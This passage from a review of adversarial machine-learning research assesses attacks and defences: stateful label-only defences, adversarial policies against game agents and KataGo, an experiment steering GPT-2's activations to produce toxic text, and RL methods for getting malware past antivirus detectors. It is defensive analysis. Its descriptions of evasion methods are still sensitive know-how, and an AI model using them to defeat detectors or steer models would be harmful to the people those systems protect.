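Tsingenopoulos and colleagues support this design with three propositions. In the first, they claim that a model can keep HopSkipJump's distortion above a chosen threshold only if it sometimes withholds its top label and its answer depends on the history of queries as well as the current image.

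The proof relies on an existing theorem that, when the model answers truthfully, HopSkipJump converges to a point where small moves bring no further improvement. The proof assumes that such a point is always within the threshold, but if the model's boundary is far from the original input, the attack could converge and still have high distortion. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks with a limited number of queries. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's average distortion against one model that always answered truthfully was still 3.41 after 5,000 queries, above the paper's success threshold of 3.

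The argument for using the query history is sounder but narrower. If an attacker and an honest user submit the same image, a fixed rule without memory has to give both the same answer. A perfect defence, which misleads every attacker and no honest user, therefore needs some context beyond the image. A defence without that context could still be useful, even if it occasionally makes mistakes.

According to the second proposition, an attack with fixed settings does worse against a defence that gives false answers. For HopSkipJump, the proof covers the limit in which the defence catches every shifted copy and each counts as −1. The weighted average then contains no information about the boundary. The proof doesn't establish how much the defence harms the attack when it catches, say, a tenth of the copies.

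The second-label rule may not produce that limit. Near the boundary, a copy on the horse side might score 0.51 for "horse" and 0.49 for "frog", so its second most likely label is "frog". If the defence applied the rule to every copy, it would reverse all the signs, and the attacker's estimate would point exactly opposite to the right direction. An attacker who guessed this could reverse the estimate. Elsewhere, the paper describes the false answer as a label that counts as a failure for the attacker, which is a different rule.

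In their proof for BAGS, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that false answers leave the next image farther from the original, but their formula implies the opposite. The step towards the original is proportional to 1.3 − min(λ, 1), where λ is the share of recent queries that returned the target label. False answers lower λ, which makes the step longer. If λ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next image ends up closer. Longer steps may fail more often, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

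The third proposition states that an attacker can learn to evade the defence by reinforcement learning, using only yes/no outcomes, and that a neural network will reach the best possible policy. The attacker's reward is the number of queries that the defence doesn't catch. If the defence stays fixed, the standard policy-gradient theorem shows how to estimate the direction in which to adjust the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will reach the best one. The reward also ignores whether the attack works, so an attacker could maximize it by sending unrelated photographs. To compute the reward, the attacker must know which queries the defence caught, but the defence's false answers are meant to hide this.

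A corollary states that the defender can likewise learn the best response to a fixed attacker. When both learn at once, each faces a changing opponent, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold. They therefore need experiments to determine whether learning helps in practice.

### Fixed and learning opponents

The main experiment used 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images that started 20.01 apart on average. An attack succeeded if it reached the target label with a distortion of at most 3. That is ten times the limit in most of Domico and colleagues' benchmark, but these attacks are targeted and can use only labels.

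The distortions in the table are averages after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries. The success rates appear to be for the full 5,000. "Frozen" means the opponent had already been trained and no longer changed.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS distortion | BAGS success | HopSkipJump distortion | HopSkipJump success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 8.27, 7.86, 7.26 | 5% | 3.42, 1.43, 0.41 | 100% |
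| Learning | None | 1.26, 0.71, 0.49 | 100% | 3.14, 1.31, 0.39 | 100% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 15.27, 15.26, 15.20 | 0% | 11.14, 10.81, 10.33 | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed | 2.63, 2.03, 1.77 | 93% | 5.68, 3.61, 2.12 | 85% |
| Fixed | Learning | 20.01, 20.01, 20.00 | 0% | 17.17, 16.35, 15.56 | 0% |
| Learning | Frozen | 6.28, 5.45, 4.52 | 30% | 13.19, 11.82, 10.69 | 2% |
| Frozen | Learning | 19.52, 19.40, 18.95 | 0% | 16.48, 16.13, 15.69 | 0% |
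| Both learning, best case for attacker | | 9.95, 9.80, 9.80 | 5% | 10.30, 9.04, 7.55 | 23% |
| Both learning, best case for defender | | 19.85, 19.85, 19.85 | 0% | 14.46, 13.93, 13.08 | 1% |

Without a defence, learning greatly improved BAGS but barely changed HopSkipJump, whose standard settings were already good. A simple search for better fixed settings might have helped BAGS almost as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

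The fixed defence reduced HopSkipJump's success rate from 100% to 7%, and training the attacker raised it to 85%. The learning defence was much harder to beat. From that point on, the attackers on CIFAR-10 could also rotate, shift or brighten their queries to make them look unrelated, but these changes can alter the label and so disrupt the search. Even against a frozen defence, the retrained HopSkipJump succeeded only 2% of the time.

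On MNIST, retraining the attackers against a frozen defence raised their success rates to 39% with BAGS and 36% with HopSkipJump. Retraining the defence brought both rates back to zero. A defence that withstands current attackers may therefore need retraining once attackers have adapted to it.

Adversarial training of the victim model helped much less. On CIFAR-10, both learning attackers still had a 100% success rate, and their distortion after 5,000 queries rose only to 0.73–0.79. The training also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 91.7% to 87.8%.

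When the attacker and defender learned at the same time, the results varied widely. With BAGS, the final distortion was 9.80 in the attacker's best case and 19.85 in the defender's. These are selected extremes, and the table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so small differences elsewhere in it may also be due to chance.

### Why a refusal helps the attacker

Blacklight, a stateful defence from 2022, computes a compact fingerprint of every query and refuses queries that are too similar to earlier ones. A refusal stops the attacker from learning the label, but it also reveals that the query was too similar. The attacker can send altered copies of one image, changing each a little more than the last, until the defence accepts one. The attacker then knows roughly how far apart its queries must be.

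*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng and Hooda, 2023) introduces OARS, a method that exploits this weakness. It uses early queries to infer how the defence works, then spaces later queries so that they avoid being blocked but still advance the attack. Feng and Hooda report that adding OARS to six existing attacks raised success rates against recent stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

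When the defence returns false labels, the answer "horse" could mean either that the attacker has crossed the boundary or that the defence has caught the query. But an attacker can resubmit a barely altered copy of a frog photograph that the model has already labelled correctly. If the answer is suddenly "horse", the attacker would have reason to suspect a false label.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested Blacklight and OARS on the same 100 image pairs, but without explicit refusals. Whenever Blacklight would have refused a query, the attacker received a label other than its target, and OARS treated every such label as a refusal.

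| Attacker | Defender | BAGS distortion | BAGS success | HopSkipJump distortion | HopSkipJump success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Blacklight | 9.55, 9.32, 9.17 | 0% | 8.41, 8.19, 7.80 | 15% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 9.46, 9.46, 9.46 | 1% | 6.54, 5.83, 4.67 | 50% |
| Learning | Blacklight | 2.26, 1.39, 1.32 | 98% | 4.55, 3.08, 2.44 | 78% |
| OARS | Frozen defence | 20.01, 20.01, 20.01 | 0% | 7.07, 6.38, 5.53 | 50% |
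| OARS | Defence retrained against OARS | 20.01, 20.01, 20.01 | 0% | 11.03, 11.00, 10.95 | 5% |

The learning attacker beat Blacklight without seeing any refusals, so hiding refusals is not enough to protect a fixed defence. OARS did far worse here than in Feng and Hooda's experiments, which is consistent with refusals being valuable to it. However, the comparison puts OARS at a disadvantage because OARS depends on refusals, which the test removed.

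Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also claim that their defence protects about as well against attacks it wasn't trained on, but the results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, OARS with HopSkipJump succeeded 50% of the time against the frozen defence, as often as against Blacklight. Only retraining the defence against OARS reduced this to 5%. On MNIST, however, the frozen defence stopped OARS completely.

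### What honest users pay

In the main experiment, about half of all queries belonged to an attack, and the defences reduced accuracy for honest users by less than 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. Most services receive a much smaller share of hostile queries. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues removed the attacks without retraining the defence, accuracy fell from 91.7% to between 90.5% and 90.9%. That would mean roughly 7,000 to 12,000 more wrong answers per million honest queries.

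A false label looks like any other answer, so a user who receives one does not know to try again or ask a person, as they would after a refusal. This defence also changes the part of the output that most users rely on, whereas the randomized scores discussed earlier leave the predicted label intact.

In some applications, the defence could give wrong answers to honest queries more often than it did in the test. Those queries were dataset images with random noise added. A car's camera may send dozens of almost identical pictures of the same stop sign within seconds, a pattern similar to HopSkipJump's queries. If the defence mistook them for an attack, it could return the wrong label for several frames in a row. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest retraining the defence when the share of hostile queries changes, but an operator would first have to know that share.

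## Experiments in which the attacker sees the model's internals

An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier has little reason to learn a policy, because it can compute the gradient and use it to alter the image directly. Learning is more useful when the victim is an agent that makes a long series of decisions, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program. The gradient shows how a change to the agent's current observation affects its next action, but not what will happen as a result of that action.

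Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour worth 5 points or head for a narrow bridge, where it earns 10 points for crossing and 0 for falling off. It normally chooses the bridge 80% of the time and then crosses safely 90% of the time, so it averages 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 points. An attacker who alters what the robot sees can shift the probability that it chooses the bridge by up to 0.2 and the probability that it then crosses safely by up to 0.6.

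An attacker that makes the robot's best action less likely at every step steers the robot away from the bridge. The robot then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points. An attacker that plans ahead sends the robot to the bridge every time and interferes there, so the robot gets only 3 points. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use an example of this form to prove that minimising the probability of the best action can miss the strongest attack. They prove the same for three other attacks that treat each step separately.

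Full access to the agent doesn't remove the need for trial and error. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the gradient for an attacker that adjusts its alterations through the victim's network. It is the average over episodes of

Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | ν(sₜ)),

where ν(sₜ) is the altered observation, π gives the victim's action probabilities and Q is the reward that the victim can expect after an action. The attacker can compute the last factor exactly from the victim's weights. Q also depends on the environment, so the attacker has to estimate it by watching what happens. An episode is now a whole game or task instead of an attack on one image.

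### What an attacker can see of an agent

The levels of access to an agent roughly match those for a classifier:

| Access level | What the attacker sees | Classifier equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Who won, or how much reward the victim earned | Success or failure |
| Actions | What the victim does at each step | Label-only |
| Action probabilities or values | How likely each action is, or how much future reward the victim expects | Score access |
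| Activations | The numbers inside the victim's network as it decides | Part of white-box access |
| Weights | Everything above, and gradients | White-box access |

What the attacker can change also matters. Some attackers alter the victim's observations directly. Others can only act in the same environment, like a pedestrian who can step in front of a self-driving car but can't edit its camera image.

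### An opponent that wins by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied attackers that can affect the victim only through their actions in a shared environment. The victims are simulated robots that had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, a method in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker controls the opposing robot. The victim no longer changes, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. It trains with PPO for 20 million steps and receives a reward only at the end of each game.

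In one game, the victim has to run past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the best of five trained attackers won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the victim stumble. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games. When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the victim, the victim won 99% of games, so the attacker had been winning by influencing what the victim saw.

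The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where an attacker that falls over loses immediately. Attackers won 88%, 62% and 45% of games against three humanoid victims, and ordinary opponents won more often than the attackers against the last two.

This attacker sees neither the victim's action probabilities nor its activations, yet it needed less than 3% as many training steps as the victim. A strong attack on an agent therefore doesn't require access to its internals, though access may make the attack faster to learn or more effective.

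### Predicting the victim's next move

An attacker that can query the victim's network can use its outputs to plan. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Their attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and receive its move probabilities and estimated chance of winning, but it couldn't see the weights. They call this "gray-box" access. The attacker looked several moves ahead, as KataGo does, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

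More accurate predictions of the victim's replies can greatly raise an attacker's win rate. KataGo normally searches through possible moves before it plays. Against a version that examined eight positions per move, one attacker won 15% of games when it predicted replies from the network alone and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. Simulating the search took about eight times as much computation but required no further access to the victim.

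Wang and colleagues' strongest attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Training their attackers took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attackers lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting specific weaknesses.

### Reading the victim's mind in football

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested whether it helps an attacker to see inside the victim. They introduced white-box adversarial policies, which observe the victim's internal state along with the game. The main test uses a simulated football match in which each agent controls a team of 11. Casper and colleagues trained four kinds of attacker with PPO against each of 20 frozen victims:

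- The black-box attacker sees only the pitch.
- The action-and-value attacker also sees the probabilities of the victim's 19 possible actions and the victim's estimate of its future reward.
- The activation attacker sees the pitch and the last layer of activations in the victim's network.
- The full attacker sees all of this information.

The attacker receives the extra information before it chooses its own action, so it can predict fairly well what the victim is about to do. It can also reverse the sign of the victim's value estimate to judge its own prospects, because what is good for one team is bad for the other.

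All three white-box attackers learned faster than the black-box attacker and finished with better results. The two that observed activations did best, and were as strong after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker was after 50 million. Every attacker trained for 50 million steps with the same actions and reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the observation, much as the traffic-sign experiment did. Here, though, the extra information had a large and lasting effect.

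The activations may have helped largely because they summarize the match, rather than because they reveal the victim's intentions. The black-box attacker must learn from scratch to interpret a stack of images with 72 × 96 × 16 = 110,592 values, which the victim's last layer already condenses after 50 million steps of training. An attacker might benefit almost as much from the activations of some other trained football agent, but Casper and colleagues didn't test this. However, the action-and-value attacker received only 20 extra numbers and still beat the black-box attacker, which suggests that information about the victim's plans accounts for at least part of the gain.

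The white-box advantage was smaller in the other experiments. In one, the attacker alters the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, to make it produce toxic text. The white-box attacker learned faster than the "black-box" one, but after 150,000 steps the two performed about equally well. The "black-box" attacker in this test can also alter the model's activations but can't read them, so it has far more power than an ordinary black-box attacker. Each episode lasts only one step, so neither attacker needs to plan ahead.

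Casper and colleagues then tried to make simulated running robots more robust by training them against white-box attackers. They tested the robots under 64 combinations of friction and body mass. Robots trained against white-box attackers did no better than those trained against black-box attackers. Training against a stronger attacker is therefore not necessarily better, at least in a simple environment.

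### Learning the direction, computing the change

Casper and colleagues' football attackers use internals only as observations. Sun and colleagues use the victim's gradient to carry out the attack. Their method, PA-AD, alters what the victim sees and splits the work between a learned policy, called the director, and a calculation, called the actor. Against a victim that always takes its top-rated action, each step works as follows:

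1. The director observes the true state and picks an action â that it wants the victim to take.
2. The actor searches for an altered observation s̃, within the distortion limit, that gives â the greatest lead over every other action. It maximises π(â | s̃) − max π(a | s̃), where the second term covers all actions except â.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the environment moves to its next state.
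4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and learns from it.

If the victim chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities, the director instead picks a direction to shift those probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the limit allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest possible attacks always pushes to the limit, so the director doesn't have to learn how far to shift them.

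The split makes the learning problem much smaller when the victim sees images. An image of 84 × 84 pixels in three colours has 21,168 values, while the Atari game Pong has six actions. The director chooses one of these actions or sets six numbers, and the gradient determines the thousands of small changes to the image.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced the natural comparison for PA-AD, an RL attacker that chooses all the changes to the victim's observations itself. Sun and colleagues call it SA-RL. It doesn't use the victim's weights. In theory, both methods can find the strongest attack if they solve their learning problems perfectly. PA-AD also needs an exact actor, but the actor in these experiments usually takes a single gradient step.

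The table shows the victim's average reward, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The third column gives the best result among attacks without a learned attacking policy. The first four rows are Atari games and the rest are simulated robots.

| Task | No attack | Best without a learned policy | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
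| Alien | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On the Atari games, SA-RL had almost no effect, while PA-AD drove the Pong victim to the lowest possible score. The benefit of planning varied by game. In Freeway, a simple gradient attack left the victim with 12 points and PA-AD left it with 9, but in Alien, PA-AD left the victim with a third of the reward it kept under the gradient attack. On the robots, whose observations contain only 11 to 111 numbers, SA-RL was competitive with PA-AD and had the better average on HalfCheetah. PA-AD's lead was largest on Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers.

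The Atari tests limit the attacker to extremely small changes. In Pong, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker could make such a change only by editing the pixel values inside the victim's software. The results show how fragile the networks are, but they are little help in judging what an attacker could do by holding something up to a camera.

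### Did both attackers have the same chance?

On the Atari games, Sun and colleagues trained both attackers with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps, which was 5 million steps for the victims in the table. This is a fair test of which method learns faster, but it doesn't show that SA-RL would fail with much more training.

The comparison on the robot tasks is less even. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers with different settings and reported the strongest. For SA-RL, they used settings that had worked well for ordinary PPO training. Picking the best of 50 favours PA-AD, which matters most where the gap between the two methods is small, as on Walker.

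A separate test on Walker suggests that PA-AD's advantage is nonetheless real. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each method. Only one SA-RL combination brought the victim's reward down to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. About 10% of the PA-AD combinations brought it below 1,000, and another 10% brought it below 2,000. An attacker trying 50 random combinations would have about a 99.5% chance of finding one of PA-AD's best settings, but only about a 21% chance of finding SA-RL's single good one. The table's best-case figures of 804 and 1,086 don't show this large difference in reliability.

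The choice of attacker can also change how robust an agent appears. One Ant agent had been trained for robustness, but not against either attacker. It still earned 2,511 under SA-RL but fell to −1,296 under PA-AD. A developer who tested it only with SA-RL would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Developers normally have full access to their own agents, so they have little reason to run only black-box tests.

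### Observation, actions or reward

The model's internals helped the attacker through its observations in one set of experiments and through its actions in the other. Casper and colleagues changed only the observation, and their football attackers learned up to ten times faster. Sun and colleagues' two attackers observe the same state and receive the same reward, so PA-AD's advantage comes from its actions.

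Having fewer numbers to choose explains only part of PA-AD's advantage. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the attacker has only two numbers to alter. Yet SA-RL lowered the victim's reward only to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45, almost the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues point out that the victim's reward is sparse in this task, which makes it hard to learn by exploring. PA-AD's actor tries only the alterations that push the victim's behavior as far as possible.

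The actor also makes the attack strong before the director has learned anything. Sun and colleagues note that an untrained PA-AD behaves much like MaxDiff, an attack that changes the victim's behaviour as much as possible. On Ant, MaxDiff lowers the reward from 5,687 to 1,759, nearly half of the reduction that the trained PA-AD achieves. In CartPole, where the victim balances a pole on a cart, the two methods became equally strong, but PA-AD did so sooner. Access to internals seems to have changed only the speed of learning in that small task, as theory predicts.

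Neither set of experiments tests whether internals can provide a better reward. The attacker's reward could be shaped using the negative of the victim's value estimate as the potential, which stays fixed because the victim is frozen. But the estimate could mislead the attacker, because the victim learned it during normal play and it may not fall when an attack is working. Rewards can also be improved without access to internals, as in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tailors the attacker's reward through repeated interaction with the victim.

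### A black-box rival, and a changed baseline

A more recent attack appears at first to reverse the ranking. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that take images as input, without using the victim's weights. One network is trained to predict the victim's future reward from an altered image and the victim's action. A second network learns to alter images by following the first network's gradient, which substitutes for the gradient the attacker can't access. The attacker also learns a simulator of the environment, so it needs fewer real steps.

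On five robot tasks with image observations, this attack was far stronger than PA-AD. On one task, Cheetah Run, it cut the victim's reward from 859 to 2, while PA-AD cut it to 147. It also needed 800,000 queries to the victim in training, while PA-AD needed 4 million. PA-AD was stronger on three Atari games. In Pong, for example, the victim scored −21 under PA-AD and 3 under this attack.

The robot comparison may not be a fair test of PA-AD, however. Huang and colleagues adapted it to use the same kind of image-altering network as their own attack, and they describe it as a policy that has to choose all 21,168 changes. Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD to avoid that choice. *CIVA* (2026) also describes its version of PA-AD as a policy that picks the alterations directly. The adapted PA-AD must still differ in some details from a plain black-box attacker, because it beat one on all five robot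 tasks. Even so, its weak results there are poor evidence against combining a learned direction with a computed alteration.

### What "black-box" includes when the victim is an agent

The meaning of access terms varies even more across papers on agents than across papers on classifiers, because an attacker may also have access to the victim's environment and reward. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), the attacker doesn't know the victim's policy, but it has a copy of the environment and observes every reward the victim receives and its response to each state. Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker can query the victim for actions and likewise learns from the environment's rewards.

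Gleave and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited access to the victim's actions, which it needs to play practice games. In a game where one side wins only if the other loses, the attacker can also tell from its own result how the victim did. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless describes attacks like theirs as needing no access to the victim's observations, actions or reward.

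Papers also differ in what they mean by "gray-box". Wang and colleagues' gray-box attacker can't see the weights, while the one in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) can see everything except the defence that processes the victim's inputs.

Other black-box attackers use a surrogate agent. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the surrogate learns to imitate the victim. Alterations computed on the surrogate may not work well on the victim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a simple one-step gradient attack was much weaker when it used a surrogate's gradients instead of the victim's, especially on three of the tasks. It attributes this partly to alterations that fit the surrogate too closely.

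An attacker who trains a surrogate to imitate the victim also needs examples of what the victim saw and did. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks on teams of agents when the attacker has too little information to train a surrogate. In several tasks, its attack matched or beat imitation-based attacks, which had more information about the victims.

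## Evidence from practice: surveys and attacks on malware detectors

An outside attacker has to work with whatever the deployed system returns, which is often much less than attackers in laboratory studies receive. A survey of practitioners gives a rough idea of how common each kind of access is. Malware detection provides a test of RL attackers against models that often return only "malicious" or "benign".

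### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About half had models in production, and about three-quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America. Each participant chose one project and said whether third parties could access its training data, test data, model parameters and outputs. Participants also estimated how many answers an outsider could get from the model over its lifetime.

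The largest group of participants, 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs but not see the outputs. A quarter of participants skipped at least one of the questions. Among those who answered all of them, the shares rise to 44%, 34% and 10%.

Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders white-box access, letting them both see the model and submit inputs to it. 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs, whether or not they could see the model. Both figures exclude employees and clients with special permission, who may be able to see much more.

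Grosse and colleagues also compared the query limits with the minimum number of queries used in 11 published black-box attacks. About 19% of participants did not answer the question about query limits.

| Queries open to an outsider | Share of participants | Published attacks in this range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
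| More than 100,000, with a limit | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

They conclude that research concentrates on a range that is rare in practice, and they recommend work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. An attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever queries are unlimited, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. By these figures, an attack that needs 1,000 queries fits the limits of 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 fits 29%. An attack that needs far fewer than 100 could fit up to another 15.5% of them.

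Training is the bigger obstacle for an RL attacker. Domico and colleagues' attacker may have needed around 2.5 million queries to train, which at most 17% of the systems would allow. Against the others, an attacker would have to train on a surrogate model or learn within a single attack, as Krone and colleagues' attacker does.

Over half of the participants worked with inputs made up of only 10 to 1,000 numbers, called features. With score access, an attacker could estimate the gradient for 100 features with 101 queries, compared with 3,073 for a small traffic-sign image. A tight limit on queries therefore protects a model with few features less. But the attacker may find it harder to make plausible changes. Almost 38% of participants relied on domain experts to work with their data, and an attacker might need similar expertise.

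The answers are estimates, and some of the questions were ambiguous. Grosse and colleagues treat access to "test data" as the ability to submit inputs, but many people in machine learning would take it to mean the examples developers set aside to measure accuracy. The lowest option for queries in the published questionnaire is "fewer than 10", so the group counted as allowing no queries may include systems that allow a few.

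The survey also can't show how common label-only access is compared with score access. Grosse and colleagues dropped a question about whether systems withhold confidence scores after a trial run, because it was too specific for participants whose systems don't output labels. They found no link between participants' knowledge of AI security and how much access they gave outsiders, and they suggest that the business model or the application may matter more.

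### Matching deployments to experiments

The table matches some common deployments to the closest laboratory condition. The descriptions of the image service and the face-matching gate follow Suya and colleagues' 2023 account, though any service can change what it returns.

| Deployment | What the attacker gets back | What limits queries | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online image service | Scores for a few likely labels | Fees and rate limits | Top-k |
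| Face-matching gate | Match or no match | Time, and the risk of attracting attention | Label-only, few queries |
| Antivirus product | A verdict on each file | Scanning speed | Label-only |
| Sealed detector on the attacker's own machine | Whatever the program outputs, possibly all scores | Computing time | Label-only or score, unlimited queries |
| Open detector on the attacker's own machine | Scores, weights and gradients | Computing time | White-box |
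| Spam filter of a social network | Little or no usable feedback | Automatic blocking of bulk activity | No queries |

Attackers can have different levels of access to the same detector. Someone who installs an antivirus product at home can scan altered files repeatedly and see the results. Someone who emails a file to a company that uses the same product may never find out whether the scanner flagged it, but could still practise on a copy at home.

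Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) build this difference into FRAME, a method for assessing risk. A system's owner picks one type of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, and rates conditions from 0 to 1, including how easily that attacker could alter the model's inputs. The method combines these ratings with success rates from published experiments to rank the threats. Shapira and colleagues report that its results for six real applications agreed closely with experts' judgements. That agreement doesn't show that the rankings predict real attacks. A published success rate is also a poor guide if the experiment allowed far more queries than the system does.

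### Simple tactics and hidden systems

Attackers may also have easier options than the methods researchers study. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies therefore give low priority to defences against more elaborate ones. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that were caused by the carefully computed alterations in research papers.

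Apruzzese and colleagues then examined data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

This sample could have missed the most successful attacks, because it contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, and a well-chosen alteration might make the detector confident that a page is harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Evasion does happen. Practitioners reported cases of it in an earlier survey cited by Grosse and colleagues.

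An RL attacker with label-only access doesn't need the victim model's gradient, so the slogan in the paper's title doesn't rule it out, but the paper's argument about the time and money an attack takes still applies. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the method that used more queries, though most research papers would rank it lower. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money and none that counted people's time.

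Some systems also give an attacker little to learn from. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and takes time to appear. Apruzzese and colleagues note that an attacker may not even know whether a machine-learning model caused the outcome. An RL attacker would therefore receive its reward late and could easily attribute it to the wrong alteration.

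*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors, which are not designed to respond to outsiders' queries. It cites the view that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. North and colleagues' port-scanning attacker learned from the detector's verdict on each probe, but an outsider would not normally see those verdicts.

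### Altering a program instead of a picture

*MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that commercial antivirus products usually keep their models private and return only a verdict. Attackers therefore often have label-only access, but the task differs from attacks on images in several ways.

Changing one byte of a program can stop it from running, whereas an image of a stop sign stays recognizable after small changes to any of its pixels. Attackers therefore choose from a list of edits that should preserve the program's behaviour, such as adding unused content, renaming internal parts or changing descriptive information. They also need to check that the altered program still works, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does. This check takes computing time but no queries to the detector.

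The size of a change to malware matters little because users don't inspect a program's bytes. Song and colleagues tested three unnamed commercial products and two research detectors. Changing a single byte was enough to get 33 files past the first product, 32 past the second and 3 past the third. The research detectors resisted such tiny changes but were easier to evade overall. Ranking the detectors by the smallest successful change would therefore be misleading about how well they stop an attacker who can make larger changes.

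A detector may calculate a score internally but report only whether it exceeds a threshold. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a research detector whose threshold was 0.9. An edit that lowers a file's score from 0.99 to 0.92 moves it most of the way to the threshold, but the verdict is still "malicious".

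Vendors have good reason to set the threshold high, since a lower one would catch more malware but raise more false alarms. At 0.9, this detector caught about 90% of malicious files but still wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a scan of a million files would produce about 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. The high threshold also helps the attacker, who only needs to bring the score below 0.9.

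An attacker can partly make up for the hidden score, much as Cheng and colleagues did on images by measuring the distance to the decision boundary. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Dang and colleagues on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attack uses the number of edits needed to change the verdict as a score. Dang and colleagues succeeded with every file they tested, but they had a reliable check that each altered file still behaved maliciously, which Anderson and colleagues did without.

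### An RL attacker that barely beat random edits

Anderson and colleagues gave their attacker a reward of 10 when the detector judged the altered file harmless, and 0 otherwise. It could make up to ten edits per file. They trained a separate attacker on each of four malware collections for up to 50,000 edits, then tested it on 200 new files from the same collection. They compared these attackers with one that picked its edits at random.

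| Malware collection | RL attacker | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a family of viruses) | 10% | 9% |
| Adware | 19% | 18% |

With 200 files per collection, chance could easily produce gaps of this size, the largest of which is 3 points with a standard error of about 3 points. Training did seem to make the attacker quicker, since its successful attacks typically took fewer edits than the random ones in three of the four collections. On adware, the median was 1.5 edits compared with 2.5.

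The attacker had little to learn from. During training, it succeeded between 619 and 2,444 times per collection, so at most 5% of its edits brought a reward. Many edits also involved random choices, so the same action could work once and fail the next time. For example, when the policy chose to rename part of a program, the software picked the new name at random.

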